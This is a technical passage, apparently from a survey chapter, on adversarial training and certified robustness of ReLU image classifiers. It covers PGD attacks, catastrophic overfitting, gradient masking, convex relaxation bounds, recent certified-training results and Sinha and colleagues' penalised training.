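Convergence proofs for this kind of training typically require that the inner solver's error stay below a known limit and that nearly worst-case inputs give nearly the right weight gradient. The second condition holds if the loss is smooth and strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction by at least some amount μ. An input whose loss is within τ of the maximum is then within √(2τ/μ) of the worst input, and the error in the weight gradient is at most proportional to that distance. Even then,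 the proofs usually show only that training approaches a point where the gradient is small, not that it finds the best weights.

ReLU networks generally violate these assumptions. Their scores are linear between switches and can have many separate maxima, and an attack does not show how far the perturbation it finds is from the true maximum. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers, but this version still requires a continuously differentiable function. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem, and relies on good results in practice.

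### How close attacks come to the optimum

To see whether PGD was missing much worse inputs, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They concluded that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to find much worse inputs than PGD does.

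A worse input may exist even when the results cluster like this. A ring like the seven-cycle network but with 101 inputs has a maximum of 100. On average a third of the inputs in a random start are peaks, so PGD ends at about 67, with a standard deviation of about 4. Even the best of 100,000 starts would be very unlikely to reach 90, and the chance that a single start leads to the true maximum is about 2 in 10¹⁸. The results would look as tightly clustered as those for the image classifiers, but they would all be far too low.

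Comparing attacks with exact answers gives better evidence. Marro and Lombardi built the UG100 dataset from about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they used seven methods, including FGSM, PGD and plain random noise, to search for close adversarial examples. They used the mixed-integer solver MIPVerify to compute the exact distance, in the maximum norm, to the nearest input with a different class.

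The attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10 with their strongest settings, and by 4.65% and 2.04% with faster settings. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact solver and test runs, used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. An attack that overestimates every distance by 4% gives the wrong answer at ε = 0.1 only for images whose true distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1.

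The networks were small, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and even with ordinary training they classified at most 56% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out the cases that MIPVerify did not solve to optimality, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Attacks may do worse on those cases. UG100 therefore shows that a pool of attacks can come close to the optimum on small trained networks, but it does not show this for large ones.

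A short calculation shows why gradients work so well on random networks. Suppose a network has d inputs and one hidden layer of k ReLUs. Its input weights are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, its output weights are ±1/√k with random signs, and its input has length √d. If k and d are large, the output is typically about 0.7 in size, and the input gradient also has a length of about 0.7. A step of length 2 along or against the gradient should therefore change the output by about 1.4, enough to reverse its sign. For d = 784, the input has length 28, so this step turns it by only about 4 degrees and switches about 2% of the ReLUs, which barely changes the gradient.

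Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved in 2020 that gradient steps find adversarial examples in random ReLU networks whose layers narrow quickly. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and co-workers showed that a single gradient step is enough for random networks with one hidden layer, even if they have many more hidden units than inputs. These theorems are about finding some adversarial example, which is easier than finding the worst one. They also don't cover adversarially trained networks, since training changes the weights to make the attack fail.

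### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can make an attack fail without making the network robust. Suppose a network has one input with clean value 0 and ε = 1, and that it gives the wrong class the score

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x − ½) − 1,

while the correct class has the constant score ¼. The wrong class's score rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. FGSM follows the slope at the clean input and jumps straight to x = 1, where the classifier is correct. PGD with steps of 0.1 finds the error at x = ½. Training on FGSM examples penalises only the end of the jump, so it has no reason to remove the peak in the middle.

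This happens in large networks too. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean test images and 95.1% of images perturbed by FGSM, but 0.0% of images perturbed by PGD. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a clear sign that FGSM was not finding the worst-case perturbations, because a worst-case attack could always leave the image unchanged. Mądry and colleagues attribute the results to FGSM producing a very restricted set of perturbations, to which the network can overfit.

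Researchers call the failure catastrophic overfitting because it can destroy robustness that the network already had. Cevher reports CIFAR-10 results for the best and last versions of each network saved during training. The table gives clean and FGSM accuracy for the last version. Its final two columns give the lowest accuracy under any of four multi-step attacks. BETA, explained below, is a variant of PGD training.

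| Training method | Clean, last | FGSM, last | Lowest, best version | Lowest, last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.2% | 47.4% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.3% | 51.1% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

Running a multi-step attack on a few images after each pass through the data is enough to detect the collapse, which FGSM accuracy alone would not reveal.

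### Gradient masking and how to test for it

A network masks its gradients if they give an attack little or no useful information even though inputs that fool the network exist. This can easily happen by accident. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 5 higher than the wrong one on a clean input. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no predictions, but it lowers the softmax probability of the wrong class to about e^(−500), which rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, so PGD does not move the input and the network appears robust. Attacking the difference between the two scores instead avoids this, because its gradient is still nonzero.

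Masking can also arise in networks that are partly robust. In the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, only three of the 32 first-layer filters were active, and each compared single pixels with a threshold. The network is robust to changes that keep a pixel below the threshold, because they have no effect. But if ε is large enough for the pixel to cross the threshold, the gradient at its starting value is still zero, so it doesn't show that a larger change would have an effect.

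The simplest check is to run the attack with more steps and restarts. On the MNIST network, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. If accuracy is still falling, the attack has not found all the perturbations it can that cause errors. Stable accuracy is reassuring but does not prove that the attack has found the worst case, as the ring with 101 inputs shows.

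It is also useful to test a network on adversarial examples made for another network. These should normally be weaker than examples made for the network itself. But the CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of its own FGSM examples correctly, and only 53.7% of those made for an ordinarily trained network. FGSM therefore missed weaknesses when it used the network's own gradients that it found when it used the other network's.

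One can also test an attack by increasing ε until the correct result is obvious. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and ε is at least 0.5, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always naming one class. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 using only FGSM, which must have missed most of the adversarial examples.

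Gradient-free attacks change the input, compute the output and keep changes that help. On the seven-cycle network, such an attack can escape the corner (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) if it also accepts changes that leave f unchanged. Setting the second input to 0 keeps f at 4, and then setting the third to 1 raises it to 6.

No single attack is the strongest on every network, so a good evaluation combines several and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* found that different solvers produce different kinds of perturbation, some spread over the whole image and some concentrated in a few pixels, and that combining solvers can give lower robust accuracy than any one alone. AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, consists of two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest class boundary, and a random search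 that uses no gradients.

Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in 2024, well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD in 2017. AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD, so the improvement is real. Both figures are upper limits on the share of images that are truly robust.

### Difficulties that a perfect attack would leave

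In the table of CIFAR-10 results, PGD training also lost robustness towards the end, from 43.6% to 39.5%. This is robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked test images. It can be explained without assuming a weak inner solver. To separate the two problems, one can run the training attack and a much stronger attack on the training images, then run the stronger attack on the test images. The difference in accuracy between the two attacks on the training images estimates how much accuracy is lost to the weak solver. The difference between training and test accuracy under the stronger attack is a failure to generalise. Stopping training early reduces robust overfitting but does not improve the attack.

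An attack that maximises the loss exactly can also miss a perturbation that causes an error. In an example from Cevher, one perturbation of a dog picture makes the network assign a probability of 0.49 to dog and 0.51 to cat, which is an error. Another lowers dog to 0.26 but spreads the rest over three other classes, none above 0.25, so the classification is still correct. The second perturbation has the higher cross-entropy, 1.35 against 0.71, so an exact maximiser would choose it over the first.

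*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes BETA to fix this. For each wrong class, BETA searches for a perturbation that increases that class's lead over the correct class, then trains on the perturbation that gives the largest lead. BETA's best version in the table is only slightly more robust than PGD training's best, but it loses almost no robustness by the end of training.

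Some difficulties come from the data or the size of the network. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows that for some visible perturbations, adversarial training on few examples can make a classifier less robust than ordinary training would. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same class, even though ordinary training made the same networks accurate. A better attack would not help a network that can separate the training points but is too small to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around them.

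Solving the inner problem exactly for one perturbation set would not guarantee anything about inputs outside that set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* tested image classifiers trained against either Euclidean perturbations or perturbations limited by a measure of visual similarity. Both kinds fell to 0% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack with a large budget.

The outer minimisation is also difficult. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues found in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training has larger and more variable weight gradients than ordinary training, which slows down the standard optimiser. In *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) trace part of the difficulty to a few training images on which the network is unsure. These images' influence on the weights grows exponentially with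 the strength of the attack, so the weights tend to swing back and forth to fit them. Their analysis assumes that the attack hardly changes which ReLUs are on. Under that assumption, the scores are almost linear in the input and the worst perturbation is easy to find, but training is still difficult.

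## Training on an upper bound of the worst case

An attack can only underestimate the worst loss. Certified training instead replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound U and minimises the average of U over the training examples. With two classes, a value of U below log 2 guarantees that every input in the box gets the correct label, even if nobody has found the worst one. U must be differentiable in the weights and fast to compute, since training computes it millions of times.

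It is enough to bound scores. Cross-entropy rises with each wrong class's lead over the correct class, so if uᵢ is an upper bound on the lead of wrong class i anywhere in the box, then

U = log(1 + sum over wrong classes i of e^(uᵢ))

is an upper bound on the worst loss.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes the box through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs of a layer lie between l and u in every coordinate. Let c = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint and r = (u − l)/2 the radius. Then Wx + b lies between

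Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends gives the bounds for the next layer. At the first layer, c is the clean input and every entry of r is ε. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one, so IBP costs about twice as much as running the network and less than a PGD attack with several steps.

For a linear classifier these bounds are exact. In deeper networks they are loose because an interval does not record which input produces which value, which is why the seven-cycle network's interval bound is 14. Bounding each output separately can also add looseness. If one class scores f and another scores f + 1, the second always leads by 1, but subtracting their separate intervals would allow the first to lead by 13. So it is better to compute the difference inside the last linear layer and bound that.

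The intervals also widen with depth. Weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs commonly start with variance 2/1,000 and an average absolute value of about 0.036, so the layer multiplies the radius by about 36. Even if the ReLUs halve this factor, five such layers widen the box by a factor of more than a million, making U useless at the start of training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, credit Shi and co-workers with an initialisation that keeps the growth constant from layer to layer.

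### The triangle relaxation and linear bounds

We can get a tighter bound by keeping track of how a ReLU's output y depends on its input z. If z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, then

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over this range. The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but y can be as large as −ul/(u − l). If we replace every ReLU that can switch with its triangle, maximising the output becomes a linear program, the same one a mixed-integer solver starts from. On the seven-cycle network, this linear program gives the bound of 7.

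This linear program has a variable for every unit, and solving one for each example and each wrong class would be too slow for training. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, avoid this by using its dual, a second linear program in which every allowed solution gives a valid bound on the first. Stopping short of the best dual solution makes the bound looser but not wrong. They show that the dual has the form of a network run backwards, so a single backward pass gives a bound. For an upper bound on the output, it works as follows:

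1. Start with the coefficient 1 on the output.
2. To go back through a linear layer, multiply the coefficients by the transposed weight matrix and add up the contributions of the biases.
3. At a ReLU that is always on, keep the coefficient. At one that is always off, set it to 0.
4. At a ReLU that can switch, replace y by the line u(z − l)/(u − l) if its coefficient is positive, and by αz, for some α between 0 and 1, if it is negative.
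5. At the input, the result is a linear function a·x + k. Its maximum over the box is its value at the clean input plus ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

The backward pass needs l and u for every unit, so the method first computes these with the same kind of pass, layer by layer. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), which makes the whole backward pass linear. CROWN and DeepPoly, two later methods that are mathematically identical, use α = 0 if −l ≥ u and α = 1 otherwise. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α. All these choices give the same result on the seven-cycle network, because every coefficient is positive. The two lines of each pair add up to 1, the input coefficients cancel, and the bound is 7, which matches the full linear program's bound.

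Suppose the seven-cycle network's output is the wrong class's score, and the correct class has a constant score of 6.5. The wrong class never scores above 6, so the classifier is robust on the whole unit box, but neither bound is low enough to prove it.

| Value used for the wrong class's highest score | Resulting loss |
|---|---|
| 4, from an attack stuck at a local maximum | 0.08 |
| 6, the true maximum | 0.47 |
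| 7, from the triangle relaxation | 0.97 |
| 14, from intervals | 7.50 |

Proving robustness requires a loss below log 2, about 0.69, so training on either bound would keep correcting a network that is already robust.

### Why some bounds must be loose

The 3-SAT network with one hidden layer from the hardness proofs is an even clearer example. Its output reaches n/2 exactly when its formula is satisfiable. The triangle relaxation removes what makes this problem hard, because it lets the two reward units of a variable add up to ½ even when the variable is at ½. Every penalty is 0 at the midpoint of the box, so the relaxed maximum is n/2 for every formula. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, the bound is 1½ and the true maximum is ½.

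A better relaxation may give a tight bound for this formula, but a polynomial-time bound that was always tight would solve 3-SAT. So would a polynomial-time bound that was always within some constant factor of the true maximum, because Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time relaxation must give a positive bound for some network whose maximum is 0.

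Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how loose the bounds are on trained networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that a large family of methods, including Wong and Kolter's dual and CROWN, relax each ReLU separately and so can't do better than the triangle linear program. Taking the dual of the original problem, before any relaxation, gives the same value as this linear program. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear program for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The radii it could certify were only slightly larger than Wong and Kolter's, while PGD needed a radius 1.5 to 5 times larger to find an adversarial example. A weak attack could explain part of this gap, but the linear program also came little closer than Wong and Kolter's method to the exact answers of a mixed-integer solver.

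They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation of a single unit, which considers the unit's inputs separately instead of only their weighted sum. For example, the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. When both inputs are 1, the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU's output y to be ½, which gives an upper bound of 1½. But y ≤ 1 − x₂ for all inputs in this range, and adding this constraint lowers the bound to 1, the network's true maximum.

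On the seven-cycle network, the extra constraints don't help, because setting every input and every unit to ½ still gives a bound of 7. Relaxing several units together doesn't help either, unless the group includes units from all seven pairs. Leaving out one pair turns the ring into a chain, and two alternating patterns of 0s and 1s make the two inputs differ for each of the six remaining pairs. Averaging these patterns puts every input and every unit at ½ again, so this point belongs to the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all the true combinations of input and unit values. The convex hull for all 14 units gives a bound of 6, but for general graphs maximising over it means solving Max-Cut.

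For deeper networks, even relaxing whole layers together does not always give exact bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example where the first ReLU layer turns a box into a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. But the set's convex hull also contains (1, 1), halfway between the tips of the spikes, where the value is 0, so the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0. Larger output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several consecutive layers together fails in the same way if they make up at most a fixed fraction of the network, because layers that only copy their input can separate the parts that need to be relaxed together.

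Bounds can be loose even when the worst case is easy to compute. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box. Yet this function never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at one corner of the box gives the worst case. With a single input, however, every convex or monotone piecewise linear function has some network whose triangle bounds are exact. Interval bounds can also be exact for the monotone functions, but not for |x|.

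On one fixed box, rewriting the network can remove the looseness. The network

6 − ReLU(6 − f)

equals the seven-cycle network's output f on the unit box, and its interval bound is exactly 6. Mao and colleagues prove that such clipping makes their layerwise relaxation exact for any network, and they describe this as something relaxations of single units cannot do. But the example shows that even intervals can do it on a fixed box. The impossibility result of Baader and colleagues is about being exact on all boxes at once. In either case, clipping at 6 requires knowing the maximum already, so it doesn't help to find it.

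### How training makes a bound tight

Training can also make a bound tight by changing the function. Give each pair of the seven-cycle network an adjustable weight that starts at 1. If training sets one weight to 0, the ring becomes a chain of six pairs. The true maximum is still 6, but the triangle bound falls from 7 to 6, which is enough to prove robustness against the score of 6.5. The interval bound is still 12. To make it exact as well, training could remove one ReLU from each remaining pair and leave

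ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₄ − x₃) + ReLU(x₄ − x₅) + ReLU(x₆ − x₅) + ReLU(x₆ − x₇).

The interval bound is now 6, and the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) reaches it. But at the opposite pattern, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), the output dropped from 6 to 0. If fitting the data requires a nonzero output for both patterns, the network has lost accuracy.

Loose bounds also make gradient steps larger than necessary. In the example with the score of 6.5, the cross-entropy's slope with respect to the lead is 0.38 at the true maximum but almost 1 at the interval bound. A gradient step on the interval bound lowers all seven weights, including the weight of a pair that contributes nothing at the worst input.

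This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable in principle. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds that are exact to within that tolerance. But the network may be very large, and gradient descent may not find it. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 classified 67.5% of clean images correctly when trained only on interval bounds, and 88.7% when trained on PGD examples.

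### Why tighter relaxations have trained worse networks

Training with a tighter relaxation does not necessarily give a better result. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares several relaxations by training the same MNIST network with each, and intervals gave the best result. The paper measures tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of how many images a relaxation certifies at each ε. The last column of the table gives certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 after training with that relaxation.

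| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox: intervals only for units that can switch | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R): intervals inside, CROWN at the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation, also called DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

With a perfect optimiser, training with a relaxation that is always tighter could not produce a worse network. At the best weights for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies at least the same images, so its own best weights must do at least as well. hBox is always tighter than intervals, but training with it still produced a worse network, so the problem must be in the optimisation.

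Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes. One is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose a network outputs −ReLU(x + b), with x between −1 and 1. For b between −1 and 1, the true maximum and the interval bound are both 0. CROWN also gives 0 when b ≤ 0, but when b becomes positive, CROWN changes α from 0 to 1 and the bound becomes 1 − b, so it jumps from 0 to almost 1. Just above the jump, gradient descent raises b to lower the bound, although lowering b very slightly would return the bound to 0. The hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) bounds also have jumps.

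The other cause is sensitivity, meaning that the loss can depend on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way. As long as no sign changes, an interval bound is linear in the weights of any one layer. In Wong and Kolter's relaxation, by contrast, each factor u/(u − l) depends on the weights of earlier layers, and the backward pass multiplies these factors from layer to layer. The bound is continuous, but its gradient at the current weights can be a poor guide to how it changes a short distance away.

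These findings apply to tight relaxations only when they are used in gradient training. Jovanović and colleagues found that modifying the relaxations to improve one property often harmed another. Stefan Balauca and co-workers have since improved training with tight relaxations by applying Gaussian smoothing to the loss. Tighter relaxations are still preferable for verifying a finished network, which doesn't require gradients with respect to the weights.

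### Mixing attacks with bounds

The best current methods for ReLU networks train on something between an attack and an interval bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes a family called expressive losses. They have a setting α between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes above. At α = 0 the loss is that of the attacked input, at α = 1 it is the interval bound, and in between it rises continuously. Three methods do this in different ways:

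- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with weight α on the interval loss.
- CC-IBP averages the leads of the wrong classes first, then computes the loss.
- SABR computes interval bounds over a small box that contains the attacked input and lies inside the full box.

For the earlier seven-cycle network with the score of 6.5 and α = 0.01, an attack that finds the true maximum of 6 gives a loss of 0.54 with MTL-IBP and 0.51 with CC-IBP. Both are close to the true worst-case loss of 0.47. For SABR, a box of radius 0.1 around (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) contains the worst input. In that box, six units can reach 1 and two can reach 0.2, so the interval bound is 6.4 instead of 14 and the loss is 0.64.

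None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the attack gets stuck at 4, MTL-IBP gives 0.15, well below the true value. A small training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to certify it after training, usually by using branch and bound to tighten its bounds. The interval term is there to keep the network simple enough for the verifier to succeed.

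Very little weight on the interval bound is necessary. Melis and colleagues varied this weight between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered it, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, then fell sharply when the verifier could no longer prove that the classifications were robust.

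Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been trained adversarially. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to CC-IBP that keeps the inputs to the student's last layer close to the teacher's. In six runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student's class probabilities on attacked images to match the teacher's on clean ones, and adds the interval loss. When the teacher spreads its probability over several classes, the student has a finite margin to match, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows.

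### Certified accuracy in 2026

For each AD-CERT network, Melis and colleagues report accuracy on clean images, accuracy under AutoAttack, and the share of images that α,β-CROWN certified. The last two columns are for the teachers, which had the same seven-layer architecture but were trained only on PGD examples.

| Images and ε | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack |
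|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 88.7% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 46.8% | 33.2% |

On MNIST, certified training reduces clean accuracy by almost nothing, and at ε = 0.3 the student even resists AutoAttack better than its teacher. In 2017, Wong and Kolter could guarantee an error of at most 5.8% at ε = 0.1, and that bound is now about 1.5%. The loss of clean accuracy is largest on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the student loses 20 points.

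Mixing in attacks has helped most at small radii. Compared with training on intervals alone, AD-CERT raises certified accuracy from 56.0% to 65.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.8% to 28.2% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy rises only from 35.3% to 35.8%. This gain could be chance, since De Palma's 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist at the same radius is half a point either way, even after averaging six runs.

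AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compare, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it is only half a percentage point ahead of CC-Dist, which reached 64.6%. At 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, 40.4%. SortNet doesn't use ReLUs, and its design limits how fast its output can change. Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger network reached roughly 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but that accuracy is not certified.

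### Telling a loose bound from a network that is not robust

When a certificate fails, the quickest check is to run several strong attacks. If one finds a misclassified input in the box, the network isn't robust there and no bound can certify it. If they all fail, the next step is to tighten the bound. In the seven-cycle network, the correct class scores 6.5. Intervals bound the wrong class's score at 14, the triangle relaxation at 7 and the semidefinite program at 6.65, all too high for a certificate, but branch and bound proves that the score stays below 6.5. A bound that keeps falling while the attacks find nothing suggests that the original bound was loose, but only a completed proof or a misclassified input shows whether the network is robust.

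The linear program also shows where its bound is loose. We can run the real network on the input in its solution. If the real output equals the bound, the bound is exact. Otherwise, some ReLUs have different outputs in the solution than in the real network, and these are good candidates for splitting. In the seven-cycle network, this happens at the midpoint, where the relaxed output is 7 and the real output is 0, because all 14 units have the value ½ in the relaxation instead of 0.

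We can measure the gap between the bounds and the true worst case by varying ε. If the correct class's score is 5, intervals certify the seven-cycle network for every ε below 0.18, and the triangle relaxation certifies it for every ε below 0.36. Adversarial examples exist only when ε is just above 0.42 or larger. The triangle relaxation therefore fails at ε = 0.4 because its bound is too loose, but at ε = 0.45 it fails because the network does have an adversarial example.

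For a whole test set, the share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this leaves 3.3% of the images undecided for the AD-CERT network. The gap can be much larger for adversarially trained networks. De Palma ran branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image on the first 500 test images at the same radius, and certified 1.2% of them for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. Under AutoAttack, which he ran on the whole test set, the teacher's accuracy was 73.3% and the student's 70.7%. The teacher may well be more robust, but only the student has been proven robust on most of the 500 images.

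## Changing the problem so that it becomes tractable

Solvers, attacks and bounds all address the same inner problem, which is to find the worst input in a box. We can also replace that problem with an easier one. Sinha and colleagues let the adversary move an input any distance but subtract a penalty that grows with the distance. Randomised smoothing keeps the limit on distance but certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

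### A price instead of a limit

Let γ be the price per unit of squared Euclidean distance. The penalised inner problem is

φ(θ, x, y) = max over x′ of [ loss(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ],

and training minimises the average of φ over the examples. A high price keeps the worst input close to x, and a low price lets it move further away.

The penalty helps because it curves downwards in every direction. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is L-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most L times the distance moved. Along any straight line, the second derivative of the loss is then at most L, and the penalty subtracts 2γ from it. If γ is greater than L/2, the result is negative everywhere, so the penalised objective is strongly concave and has a single peak. Gradient ascent with a small enough step size converges to that peak from any starting point. Sinha and colleagues state the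 condition as γ > L because they assume less curvature in the penalty, as with half the squared distance.

For an example with one input, let the clean input be 0 and the loss be

2 + x/2 − sin 2x.

The loss has second derivative 4 sin 2x, so L = 4 and any penalty coefficient γ above 2 makes the penalised objective concave. With γ = 3 and a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent moves from 0 to −0.150, −0.201, −0.214 and −0.218. The peak is at −0.219, where the loss is 2.31 and the penalised objective is 2.17.

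Strong concavity also limits how far the current value of the objective can be below the maximum. If the objective curves downwards by at least μ and its slope at the current point is g, the maximum is at most g²/(2μ) higher than the current value. Here μ = 2γ − L = 2, and after four steps the slope is about −0.007, so the objective is within 0.00002 of its maximum.

With γ = 0.1, the guarantee fails. Gradient ascent from the clean input again moves left and stops at x = −0.63, where the penalised objective is 2.60. The true maximum is 3.62, at x = 2.36.

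The solution for γ = 3 is also the exact worst input within distance 0.219 of the clean one. Any input in that range with a higher loss would have a penalty no larger than the solution's, so its penalised loss would exceed the maximum, which is impossible. Penalised training therefore solves a problem with a hard limit on distance, but we can't choose the limit in advance, and it may differ between examples. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the worst input lies at a distance of ‖∇loss‖/(2γ), with the gradient taken at that input. Since γ must exceed L/2, this distance is always less than ‖∇loss‖/L, so the perturbations are very small when the loss curves sharply relative to its slope.

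### Why the method needs smooth activations

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so a ReLU network generally has no finite L, and no price is high enough to guarantee a single peak. The seven-cycle network, with its clean input at (½, …, ½), shows what can go wrong. Take its output as the objective and let γ = 10. Gradient ascent can stop at

(0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4),

where the output is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.4, for a total of 0.4. But the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5) gives 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. In general the two values are 4/γ and 6/γ, as long as the inputs stay inside any limits on their range. Raising the price brings both peaks closer to the clean input without merging them.

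Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. Its slope approaches 1 from both sides of 0, so the slope doesn't jump there. The researchers compared ELUs with ReLUs by training networks to classify points in the plane as belonging to an inner disc or an outer region. Penalised training produced an almost circular boundary with ELUs but an uneven one with ReLUs.

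### The training algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the paper is the PGD training loop with a different inner search. Starting from each training example, it runs gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty until this difference is close to its maximum. The penalty replaces the projection onto the box. The algorithm then updates the weights with a small gradient descent step on the loss at the input it found.

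This method has stronger theoretical support than PGD training. A strongly concave objective has only one maximiser, so the ties that complicate Danskin's theorem cannot occur. φ is therefore differentiable, and if the search finds the maximiser, the gradient of φ with respect to the weights equals the loss gradient at that input.

The convergence theorem assumes that the loss is smooth in both the weights and the input, and that the gradients of φ do not vary too much from one example to another. After T steps, the average squared length of the training objective's gradient is at most a constant divided by √T, plus an error from stopping the inner search early. That error is proportional to the inner search's tolerance and inversely proportional to γ − L, and it does not shrink as T grows. Apart from this error, the rate is the same as for ordinary training with a nonconvex loss.

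### A certificate for a whole distribution

The penalised problem can also be understood without γ. Imagine an adversary who can perturb every example in a dataset, as long as the average squared distance moved is at most ρ. With 100 examples and ρ = 0.01, the adversary can move every example by 0.1, or move one by 1 and leave the other 99 unchanged. The Wasserstein distance used here is the smallest average squared distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into another, so the adversary can choose any distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the data.

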